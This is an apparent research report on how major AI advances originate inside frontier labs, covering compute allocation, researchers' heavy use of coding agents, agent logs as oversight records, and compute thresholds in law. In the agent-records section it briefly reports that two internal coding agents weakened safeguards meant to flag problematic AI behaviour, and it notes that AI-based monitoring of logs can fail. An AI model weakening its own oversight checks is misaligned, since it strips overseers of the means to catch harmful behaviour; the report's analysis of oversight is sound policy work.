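DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that multi-head latent attention began as one researcher's idea. The method reduces the memory a Transformer needs to generate text. The model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and each step uses keys and values calculated from all the preceding text. The model stores these to avoid recalculating them, so a long conversation takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version from which the model can recover what it needs. DeepSeek introduced the method in its V2 model in May 2024 and reported that this store was 93 per cent smaller than in its previous large model. A lab could then serve more users or handle longer texts with the same chips.

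Liang told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that a young researcher, whom he did not name, had been studying how attention methods had developed and suddenly thought of an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which took several months to make the idea work. Liang also said in the interview that his staff could use the company's chips to try ideas without asking for approval, which would make this a permitted project.

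Liang is a reliable source on when he gave the idea a team. He can't be as sure of what the researcher did before telling anyone, and he doesn't say how long that period lasted or whether a team leader knew. The story may also be too simple, since Chinese press reports have credited two researchers with important parts of the method and the V2 paper lists well over a hundred authors.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

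OpenAI's reasoning models had a less clear-cut origin. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developers train it with reinforcement learning that rewards attempts ending in a correct result. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, after years of official research on mathematical problem-solving. In 2021 its researchers published a collection of school mathematics problems for testing models. In May 2023 another group, including Hunter Lightman and Sutskever, showed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a system trained to check each step of a solution was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained to check only the final answer.

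Lightman told TechCrunch in 2025 that research at OpenAI was bottom-up, and that the company backed o1 once he and his colleagues had shown it the evidence. TechCrunch also reported that Daniel Selsam led a team that developed the approach after an early breakthrough in 2023, and that its work became part of a larger project whose leaders included Sutskever, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. Researchers at OpenAI had to negotiate with leaders for staff and chips, and a striking early result was their best argument.

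The same research led to one of the few public disputes about when a lab's top leadership learned of a new capability. In November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could be dangerous. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct, but if Reuters was right, a warning from staff reached the people with the most formal power about ten months before o1 came out.

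OpenAI's 2025 result on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, looks more like a bottom-up project. That July, the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The core team had three people, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, and their final push took about two months. Brown wrote at the time that Wei had pursued an idea few people believed in. He also said the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI, who usually know what the company's models can do months before the public.

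Few colleagues believed in the idea, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had forbidden it. OpenAI had hired Brown, a well-known researcher, to work on reasoning, and nothing he wrote suggests that the team hid its work or that a manager had turned it down. The team also depended on models and tools that many others at OpenAI had built. The company did not say how much computing the three team members used, or who agreed to it and when.

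### What leaders planned from the start

GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were much closer to ordinary corporate projects. Company leaders chose the goal, assigned people to it and paid for the computers.

Of these projects, AlphaGo comes nearest to the bottom-up cases. David Silver, who led it, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go and had earlier started a games studio with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, so the project had a friend at the top of the company. Although the company's leaders supported the project, the researchers started with a small test. In December 2014, Silver and three co-authors published a network that chose moves without looking ahead, and it beat a traditional Go program in 97 per cent of games. Less than a year later, a much larger system, which used 176 graphics chips when it played, defeated the European champion.

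GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was a bet that a much larger version of a known design would be much better. According to its paper, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, designed and led the work. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would continue to improve, based on measurements of how performance rose with size, data and computing. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. In *AI Transformed*, Shazeer estimates that the arithmetic to train GPT-3 cost around $1 million, which is a lot for a private experiment but very little compared with the value of the result.

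For GPT-4, OpenAI says it spent two years rebuilding its software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft. Before the main training run finished, its engineers predicted some of the model's results from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. An employee could not have started a project of this size on idle chips.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set the direction for Gemini in April 2023, when he merged the company's two main AI laboratories. He made Jeff Dean chief scientist and said that Dean's first task would be a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data. Dean and Shazeer were two of Gemini's three leaders when they gave the interview that Patel published as *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer had joined an earlier project because of a conversation in a hallway, whereas Gemini was a project that his chief executive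 had announced.

Chip projects are even harder for employees to start on their own. In February 2026, Dean told the podcast Latent Space that a new AI chip might take two years to design and then stay in use for three to five more. Google's chip designers have to guess what researchers will want to compute two to six years ahead, so they ask the researchers. They sometimes add a speculative feature if it takes up very little of the chip, since it wastes little space if nobody needs it. A big change requires careful experiments first.

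GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini are models, while the Transformer and multi-head latent attention are methods for building models. GPT-3, for example, was a Transformer with fairly small changes. Researchers could therefore find most new methods by following their own interests even if leaders plan nearly all of the largest models. If a list mixes models and methods, the number of bottom-up entries will depend mostly on what its author chose to include.

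### The nine cases compared

The table classifies each case using the terms defined earlier. "Leader-planned" means that senior managers chose the goal and provided resources from the start. "Early" means before the project had a strong result.

| Case | Who started it | Project type | Who with authority knew early | When leaders committed large resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | Uszkoreit, soon with Vaswani and Polosukhin | Bottom-up, probably permitted | Unknown; patent staff by May 2017 | After small experiments and publication |
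| First GPT (OpenAI, 2018) | Radford; Sutskever's share unclear | Bottom-up, permitted | Sutskever, who directed research | After a small experiment |
| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) | One researcher, according to Liang | Bottom-up, permitted | Unknown until Liang formed a team | At the idea or small-experiment stage; exact point unknown |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Several researchers; exact origin unknown | Mixed: employees' ideas within an official programme | Research leaders, including Sutskever | After small experiments |
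| Olympiad model (OpenAI, 2025) | Wei | Bottom-up, probably permitted | Unknown | Unknown; by the large-scale test at the latest |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) | Silver and colleagues, with Hassabis's support | Leader-planned | DeepMind's leaders | Support from the idea stage; most machines after a small experiment |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Amodei and colleagues | Leader-planned | OpenAI's leaders | At the idea stage, after GPT-2 |
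| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | OpenAI's leaders | Leader-planned | OpenAI's leaders | At the idea stage |
| Gemini (Google, 2023) | Pichai, Dean and Hassabis | Leader-planned | Google's leaders | At the idea stage |

The "permitted" entries fit the definition a little loosely. A research scientist at Google in 2017 did not need a scheme like 3M's 15 per cent rule, because choosing what to study was a large part of the job. Uszkoreit told a16z that the company's research had by then become more academic and open-ended than in his early years there, when it was much more closely tied to products.

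### Were any of these projects unsanctioned?

None of the nine cases has a documented period in which employees hid the work from every manager or carried on after a refusal. If at least half of all major AI advances had started that way, a random sample of nine would have at most a 1 in 512 chance of containing no such case. These nine are not a random sample, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Still, the claim that most major advances began unsanctioned needs examples to support it, and the famous ones don't qualify.

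People probably make the claim because they treat several kinds of informality as the same thing. A project can lack a written plan, colleagues can think it is foolish, and managers can be unaware of it or oppose it. The Transformer met with disbelief and seems to have had no formal plan at first, whereas House worked on his display at HP against a co-founder's order. A manager who wants to encourage new ideas may draw much the same lesson from both stories, but they are very different for safety. Google's managers could have stopped the Transformer at any time by asking the researchers to work on something else.

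Informal work like this was normal at Google long before the Transformer. Dean told Patel that in 2007 he noticed that the company's translation team had won a US government contest by a wide margin, and asked when it would launch the system. The team's leader said the system was too slow because it took 12 hours to translate a sentence. Dean worked with the team for two or three months and cut this to about a tenth of a second. He does not mention a plan or an approval, but he worked openly with the team's leader, so it would be strange to call this bootlegging.

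Some of these projects may still have had a short hidden phase. Radford, Wei or DeepSeek's young researcher could have tried something for a fortnight before telling a manager, as Masoudnia's interviewees did. Nobody has said so, but a fortnight of private tests would be easy to forget once the project had succeeded. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that most major advances began in defiance of managers, but not to establish that all of them were in the open from the first day.

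### How far to trust the stories

Most of what is known about these origins comes from people who described them years later, often with a commercial interest in the story. Jones is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that promises its researchers unusual freedom. In the talk where he called the Transformer bottom-up, he also said that such freedom was a "really good way of getting talent". As an example, he described an employee who proposed a new kind of network based on timing in the brain and got a week to explore it. Jones may well be right about what made the Transformer possible, but his account also helps promote his company.

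The story has become more of a lesson about research freedom with each retelling. MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), a Japanese investment firm's report of a later talk by Jones, says it is well known that the inventors worked in an unplanned and pressure-free environment. It then relays his advice that companies give a few teams some freedom to do research without pressure. This version leaves out the Search problems that Uszkoreit's group had worked on for two years, and the large collections of text and the engineers that Google had paid for. Liang and Lightman were also speaking about companies that compete for researchers, who like to hear that they will be free to choose their own work.

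The dates vary too. The Bloomberg column places the lunch in 2017 and says about five months of experiments followed, while Dawson writes that Vaswani began work on the Transformer in 2016. Uszkoreit's account goes back to about 2015. Each date may be right for the person concerned, since the project had no formal start. This also makes it hard to say how long the project ran before a manager noticed.

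Credit for the Transformer can be worth a lot of money. By July 2023, companies founded by the eight authors were together worth about $4.1 billion, according to the Bloomberg column. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from his company, Character.ai, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The authors therefore have reasons to emphasize their own contributions, and journalists like a story with a single hero. Patel introduces Shazeer as the person most responsible for the current AI revolution, the Bloomberg column calls Vaswani the lead author, and VentureBeat says that Jones coined the name "Transformer".

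The best check on this account is the note on the first page of the Transformer paper, which the authors agreed on before any of them was famous. The note states that they contributed equally and are listed in random order, and it credits Uszkoreit with proposing the replacement of recurrent networks and starting the effort to test it. It does not mention managers or who chose the name, but it supports the central point that the project began with an employee's proposal. There is no equally detailed record of how work on o1 or multi-head latent attention began.

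### Which cases are missing

Survivorship bias affects these cases as much as the older ones. Jones recalls that just before the Transformer, many researchers were making small changes to recurrent networks, and nearly all of that work soon became irrelevant. Nobody interviews the many people who must have proposed bold replacements over lunch and seen them fail.

Some important methods are missing here because they did not start at a company. Attention came from a university group in Montreal. Researchers at Stanford led the work on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, and developed direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on people's judgements. Managers at an AI company could not have supervised the early stages of these projects. They would first have seen a published paper describing a method their own staff wanted to try.

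Labs also publish less about their methods than Google did in 2017. Most cases made public since then are ones a company wanted to talk about, which favours stories about brilliant young researchers and wise leaders who trusted them. A founder would be much less likely to mention in an interview a project that alarmed managers, or one that an employee ran after being refused permission.

Managers can miss important work even when nobody hides it. Dean told Patel that when he joined Google it had about 25 people and he could follow everything. As it grew, he lost track first of people's names and later of the projects. Eventually he would get an email saying that "Project Platypus" was launching on Friday and have no idea what it was. Shazeer replied that it was usually a very good surprise. Dean added that he could normally find the right person to ask through someone he knew, but he would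 first need to have heard of the project.

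## How do projects start inside frontier labs now?

Researchers at several frontier labs can start small projects without asking anyone, according to people who have worked at these labs or run them. They usually need somebody's agreement later, when a project outgrows the chips they can get by themselves. How a lab allocates its chips therefore strongly affects when a manager first hears of an idea. AI agents are also changing how projects start. An agent is a program in which a model writes code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps, and it lets one researcher do work that used to need several colleagues.

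### Starting without asking

The fullest inside account of OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025 after leaving the company. He worked there for just over a year, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025). When he arrived, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and learned there wasn't one. He called the company "incredibly bottoms-up", especially in research. A handful of people would start something without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it looked promising. The head of one project told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

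That project was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. French-Owen says three or four prototypes were circulating inside the company before it decided to launch one. A team of about 17, including eight engineers and four researchers, then built the product in seven weeks and released it in May 2025. French-Owen had earlier worked on an internal tool that overlapped with another team's. The duplication suggests that nobody kept a complete list of projects, although managers may have known about the rival versions and let them compete.

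Research projects grew in a similar way. In a passage that Willison quotes, French-Owen wrote that most ideas started as small experiments and the promising ones went into a bigger training run. He thought the best research managers saw the connections between many separate efforts and combined them in a larger model. Such a manager would have to know about many small experiments, but would hear of them mostly by talking to people.

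French-Owen was one engineer, who spent much of his time on products, and he added that OpenAI had since introduced a quarterly roadmap. Staff didn't ask for approval because OpenAI already expected them to choose much of their own work, so the work he describes isn't bootlegging. Most of their projects would count as permitted or tolerated. But when staff have to request approval, somebody has an occasion to ask what a project could lead to. A company that doesn't require approval loses that occasion, even if nobody is hiding anything.

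Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also started with one employee. Boris Cherny joined the company in September 2024 and began building small prototypes, as he told Gergely Orosz's newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* a year later. One of them ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and could tell him what music he was listening to. He then let it read files and run commands, and found that the model could explore a body of code by itself. Cherny has said that nobody asked him to build a terminal program. But he was on a team exploring new products, so his managers are unlikely to have objected to prototypes.

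He gave the tool to colleagues that November. About a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day, and half had used it by the fifth day. Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. Cherny recalled that the company had wondered whether to release it at all, because it gave its own staff an advantage.

Claude Code reached internal deployment without a large-scale test because the expensive part, the model, already existed. A check tied to a big training run would have missed it, and a check tied to public release would have come three months late, or not at all if Anthropic had never released the tool. Claude Code and Codex are products built around models, so they are weaker evidence about how new training methods begin. But the same model can do much more once it has access to files and a command line, so a tool like this is relevant to safety even without retraining.

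DeepSeek went further than either company in giving staff free use of its chips. In a July 2024 interview with Waves, Liang Wenfeng said there was no upper limit on the chips or people an employee could call on. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster at any time without approval and recruit any interested colleagues. DeepSeek did not assign roles in advance, but once an idea showed potential, management would direct resources to it.

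Liang gave that account six months before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. He also said in the same interview that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, never money. A company short of chips and under pressure to release its next model may struggle to keep access to them unlimited, so his description is safest to use as evidence of how DeepSeek worked in 2024.

### Who gets the chips

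A researcher with an idea for a self-correcting model would spend the first week differently at each lab. Under the system Liang described, the researcher could start a job on the training cluster the same afternoon, and a manager would notice only if the researcher wanted help or the job interfered with someone else's work. This system works best when the group is small enough to sort out conflicts itself.

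Another lab might give her an individual budget, a fixed share of the chips that she could use without explaining why. The larger the budget, the further she could take a project before anyone had to hear about it. Labs compete on how much compute they offer researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's new AI group in July 2025, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher" in the industry. That is an average, and Meta didn't say how much compute an individual could use without asking.

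Google Brain, which later merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, used internal credits to allocate chips. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before joining Google, described this "Brain Credit Marketplace" on the Latent Space podcast in 2024. Each researcher had a credit they could exchange for a number of chips that depended on supply and demand. Someone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thought this was a large part of why OpenAI beat Google to large language models, because OpenAI's leaders could put most of their chips into one project.

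Suppose 100 researchers share 5,000 chips equally, so that each person's credit is worth 50 chips. Our researcher could test her idea on 50 chips without telling anyone. To test it on 1,000, she would need her own credit and those of 19 colleagues, each of whom would want to know why her project was worth giving up their own experiments. Credits therefore make it very difficult to keep a large project secret, but the people who find out are colleagues, who generally have no power to stop her.

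Google has since moved towards central allocation, in which leaders decide which projects get chips. Jeff Dean told Latent Space in February 2026 that he had argued in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid" by fragmenting its resources. Google Research, Brain and DeepMind were all working on large models, which split the company's best people and ideas as well as its chips. Dean proposed a single effort, which became Gemini.

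In his interview with Patel, Noam Shazeer likened Brain's old credit system to a universal basic income and said that Gemini had been mostly top-down. He liked the collaboration this produced, because five groups were less likely to be building the same thing. But the top-down system also rewarded people for telling leaders that their work was going well and deserved more chips, and gave them little reason to admit that something had failed. He expected Google to combine the two approaches in future.

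The incentive Shazeer described when talking about wasted chips also affects safety. If researchers compete for chips by presenting their best results, whoever allocates the chips will hear early about impressive capabilities but may not hear about strange behaviour in a test until late, if at all.

OpenAI now also allocates large amounts of compute fairly centrally. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in a 2025 interview that senior leaders divided chips between research and products, and that the heads of research then divided the research share. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Ashlee Vance's podcast *Core Memory* late that year that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reviewed and ranked a list of about 300 projects every month or two. Chen did not say how small a project could be and still appear on the list.

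These choices can end whole lines of work. According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, OpenAI has abandoned video generation and is betting on its core language models. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and that several people working on things other than language models had received too few or none. Chen disputed the idea that the company was neglecting long-term research, and said it had hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts may be accurate, since a lab can have hundreds of small projects and still refuse most requests to expand them.

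Even work that leaders have publicly promised to support can run short of compute. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A researcher in that position can give up the work, leave the company, or carry on with whatever chips are available.

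OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) incidentally shows that those spare chips exist. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI's managers can clearly measure within days where their chips go. But people quickly found other uses for the freed chips, and a table of totals by type of model would reveal very little about those uses.

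### One researcher with many agents

Codex and Claude Code have changed the way their makers do research. In February 2026 Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, described spending $10,000 to automate his research with Codex. Willison (2026) quotes his method for running a quick experiment in a part of the company's code that he doesn't know. Codex searches the relevant Slack channels and reads the discussions. It fetches the experimental versions of the code that colleagues mention and copies the useful changes. Then it writes notes that link each piece of information to its source, and uses them to set up the experiment, including many settings that D'Oosterlinck says he couldn't have chosen without much more effort.

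According to gu-log's *OpenAI Researcher Spends $10K/Month on Codex* (2026), an OpenAI researcher spent $10,000 on Codex in one month, which made him one of the heaviest users on his team, and used it to generate more than 700 hypotheses.

Without Codex, he would probably have had to ask the colleagues who wrote that code, and they would have learned what he was trying to do. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who uses Claude Code, described a similar change in a remark that Willison (2026) quoted the same month. He used to test a new idea by building something clumsy himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. Now he can find out whether a question is worth pursuing "without taking up anyone else's time", using only the agent and a few days on a GPU.

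Researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues for help less often. OpenAI reported that attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask for technical help. The company presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, which is accurate, but it also means that fewer people learn about unusual experiments through requests for help.

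An AI agent can supply some of the expertise a lone researcher lacks and work through the night, so the researcher may get further before needing a team. This weakens Augsdörfer's argument that hidden projects are modest because one person rarely has all the expertise a modern product needs.

Agent use has grown very fast. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in OpenAI usage data that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Emberson estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

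OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), daily use in October reached $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. The monthly sum that had made D'Oosterlinck stand out in February would have covered about four days of the median researcher's use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four running at once at the day's peak.

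The agents still fail a lot. OpenAI estimated how often they completed research tasks without human help, sorted by how long a person would need:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

The success rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement could come from researchers learning which tasks suit an agent and changing what they hand over.

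A success rate of 35 per cent is more useful than it sounds when a researcher can easily run several attempts and recognise a good result. If she has three agents each attempt a six-hour task, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because agents built on the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. She also has to work out which attempt succeeded. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

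More agent activity has not meant proportionally more experiments. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that spending on agents in the November charts had risen about 900 per cent since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. In September OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per person, but its supply of chips had also grown, and it named compute as one of the limits on progress. Limited compute is the most likely explanation for the levelling-off, because an agent can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon but each one still needs chips to run on.

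Estimates of the effect on a whole lab are also smaller. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's figures are evidence against this conclusion, because they should have shown a similar effect. A rough doubling would be very large in most industries, but it is far less than the fiftyfold growth in output.

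Agents help researchers most with writing code, finding faults and looking after running jobs, which take up most of the time in a small experiment. They do little to help anyone get a large allocation of chips, so a project that needs a large-scale test must still go through the same allocation system, though it may get there with better evidence and after fewer conversations. The biggest change is to work that never needs such a test, such as a new tool around an existing model or a change to its post-training that takes little compute.

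At least until recently, most project ideas still came from people. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from humans, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A project is still bottom-up if an employee picks one of an agent's 700 hypotheses and pursues it without being asked, even though the agent came up with the idea.

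### The records agents leave

A researcher who sketches a design on a whiteboard or talks it over at lunch leaves no record that a lab could search. If she gives the same idea to an agent, she has to write down what she wants, and the lab's computers normally keep the exchange. D'Oosterlinck's agent also produced linked notes on where each part of the experiment came from. For the first time, a lab could have a written record of a project from the idea stage, before it has used any chips.

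OpenAI already analyses such records on a large scale. To measure productivity for its September report, it sorted the agents' output by type of research work and used another AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded. The categories were broad, such as writing code and monitoring runs, so an experiment that made a model better at deceiving people would probably fall into the same categories as one that made it better at arithmetic. To find the deception experiment, someone would have to search specifically for that kind of work.

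No person could do that search by reading, because at October's rate 100 researchers would generate 570 workdays of agent activity every day. A lab would have to use AI to pick out the few exchanges a human should see, and that monitoring can fail. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

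The records also have gaps. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures covered "most, but not all" use of coding agents because its tools were changing quickly. A researcher who wanted to hide a project could give the agent a false account of its purpose, or work on her own laptop with a model whose weights anyone can download. Most people have no reason to do either, so the logs should reveal informal projects much more reliably than deliberately hidden ones.

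A lab can add up what a project spends without understanding the work, so spending is harder to disguise than purpose. In spring 2026 Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, posted a screenshot of his usage dashboard, which showed $1,305,088.81 in spending over 30 days. The dashboard also recorded 7.6 million requests and broke the spending down by day and by model. Tom's Hardware reported that the money paid for about 100 Codex agents, which three people were using on an open-source project, and that OpenAI covered the cost.

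Steinberger's spending made headlines because it was so unusual. Spread over three people, it came to about $14,500 each per day. By October, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using at least $23,000 a day at list prices, so spending on Steinberger's scale would no longer have looked strange. The heavy users used ten times as much as the median researcher, so an extra $1,000 a day on a private idea would not stand out from ordinary variation. The lab also can't tell from the total what the agents were doing, unless it makes researchers register the purpose of each job before it runs.

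## How much computing power does a new idea need, and can compute rules detect it?

Half of the methods that Barnett traced in two leading open models needed no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power at which the European Union's strictest duties for AI developers begin. Laws based on compute therefore miss most new ideas when researchers first test them. They might still catch an idea later, because many methods must be shown to work in a large model before a lab will rely on them. The evidence for this is fairly good for pre-training but much weaker for post-training, where a change to an existing model that takes little compute can be enough.

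### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", although its developer can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of when they expect it to.

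The EU's Joint Research Centre describes two ways to estimate training compute in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, one based on the model and one on the hardware. The usual rule of thumb for the model-based estimate is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data, then by six. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14×10^23. The EU threshold is about 32 times that.

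The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s running at 38 to 43 per cent of their peak speed. That is about 4×10^14 operations a second for each chip and 6.4×10^18 for the whole cluster. At that rate, the cluster would reach the EU threshold in 18 days.

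Either way, the estimate covers the training of one model but not the work of inventing the methods behind it. In *The Closing Window*, a later paper on how governments could restrain AI, Barnett (2026) names two conditions for an effective threshold. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and any model a developer can train below the threshold must be safe enough to leave alone, but new methods can undermine both conditions.

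### What 36 innovations took to develop

For the 2025 study, Barnett chose two models whose makers had described their training in unusual detail, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He followed each back through its predecessors and listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had put to use. This left out ideas that other researchers cited often but the developers never adopted. He then went to the paper that introduced each innovation, estimated the compute for every model the researchers had trained for it, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined peak speed of their chips. A few examples show how widely the 36 vary:

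| Innovation | What it does | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s of equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into common fragments | 9×10^18 | Less than 1 |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaces recurrent networks | 4×10^19 | Less than 1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Stops chips from storing duplicate copies of the same numbers | Negligible | About 50 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines three ways of splitting a model across chips | Negligible | About 480 |
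| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6×10^20 | About 3 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses the stored keys and values | 1.6×10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9×10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so a researcher can check that the answer is right without training a whole model. Some need hundreds of chips for the few minutes the check takes.

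Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that this training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, the number in a standard server. He concluded that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow the progress of methods dramatically.

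The two limits overlap only in part. ZeRO, for example, is well under the limit on operations but over the limit on hardware. Barnett's table gives a hardware figure for 23 of the 36, and ten of those used both less than 10^21 FLOP and fewer than eight H100s' worth of chips. One person with one modern server could have tested any of the ten, which include the Transformer, FlashAttention and rotary position embeddings (a way to tell a model where each word stands in relation to the others).

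Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36, a twenty-sixth of the EU threshold. That fraction overstates how close it came, because Barnett added up the compute for all the models in each paper, while the threshold applies to each model separately.

Research is using more compute, though. Among the innovations that used a measurable amount, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware requirements rose about 2.1-fold a year. Chips improve by only about 1.3 times a year for the same money, so researchers were also spending more. None of the eight innovations dated 2024 would have fitted within GPT-2's compute, and seven of them used more than 6×10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That would occupy the chips for about a month and reach only a tenth of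 the EU threshold.

Barnett describes several gaps in these figures. They leave out failed runs and most of the later work that confirmed a method in larger models, so researchers used more compute than he counted. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and they could probably have managed with less under a strict limit. The study also omits whatever closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, which probably includes some research that used a lot of compute. It leaves out all of post-training too, which probably includes a lot of research that used little compute.

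### The Transformer's compute, step by step

Vaswani and colleagues trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The standard version took 12 hours and 3.3×10^18 FLOP to train, and the large version took 2.3×10^19 FLOP.

Barnett's total of 4×10^19 for the whole set of experiments may be a little low, because the paper reports results for a large model in each of two language pairs, and two large models alone would take 4.6×10^19. But even a much larger error would not change the conclusion drawn from comparing the total with the legal thresholds.

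An H100 that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, as Meta's did, would finish the 4×10^19 operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A lone researcher's code would probably run less efficiently than Meta's, but the job would still take less than a long weekend.

The EU threshold is 250,000 times the compute used in the Transformer project, and California's is 2.5 million times. The same H100 would need about 790 years to reach the EU threshold and 7,900 to reach California's. If Google's researchers had used a hundred times as much compute as Barnett estimates, the EU threshold would still be 2,500 times their total.

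### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to think that compute nevertheless matters to research. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from recurrent networks, made a 7.9-fold difference. Even with allowances for things they couldn't test, such as better training data, the total was below 100-fold.

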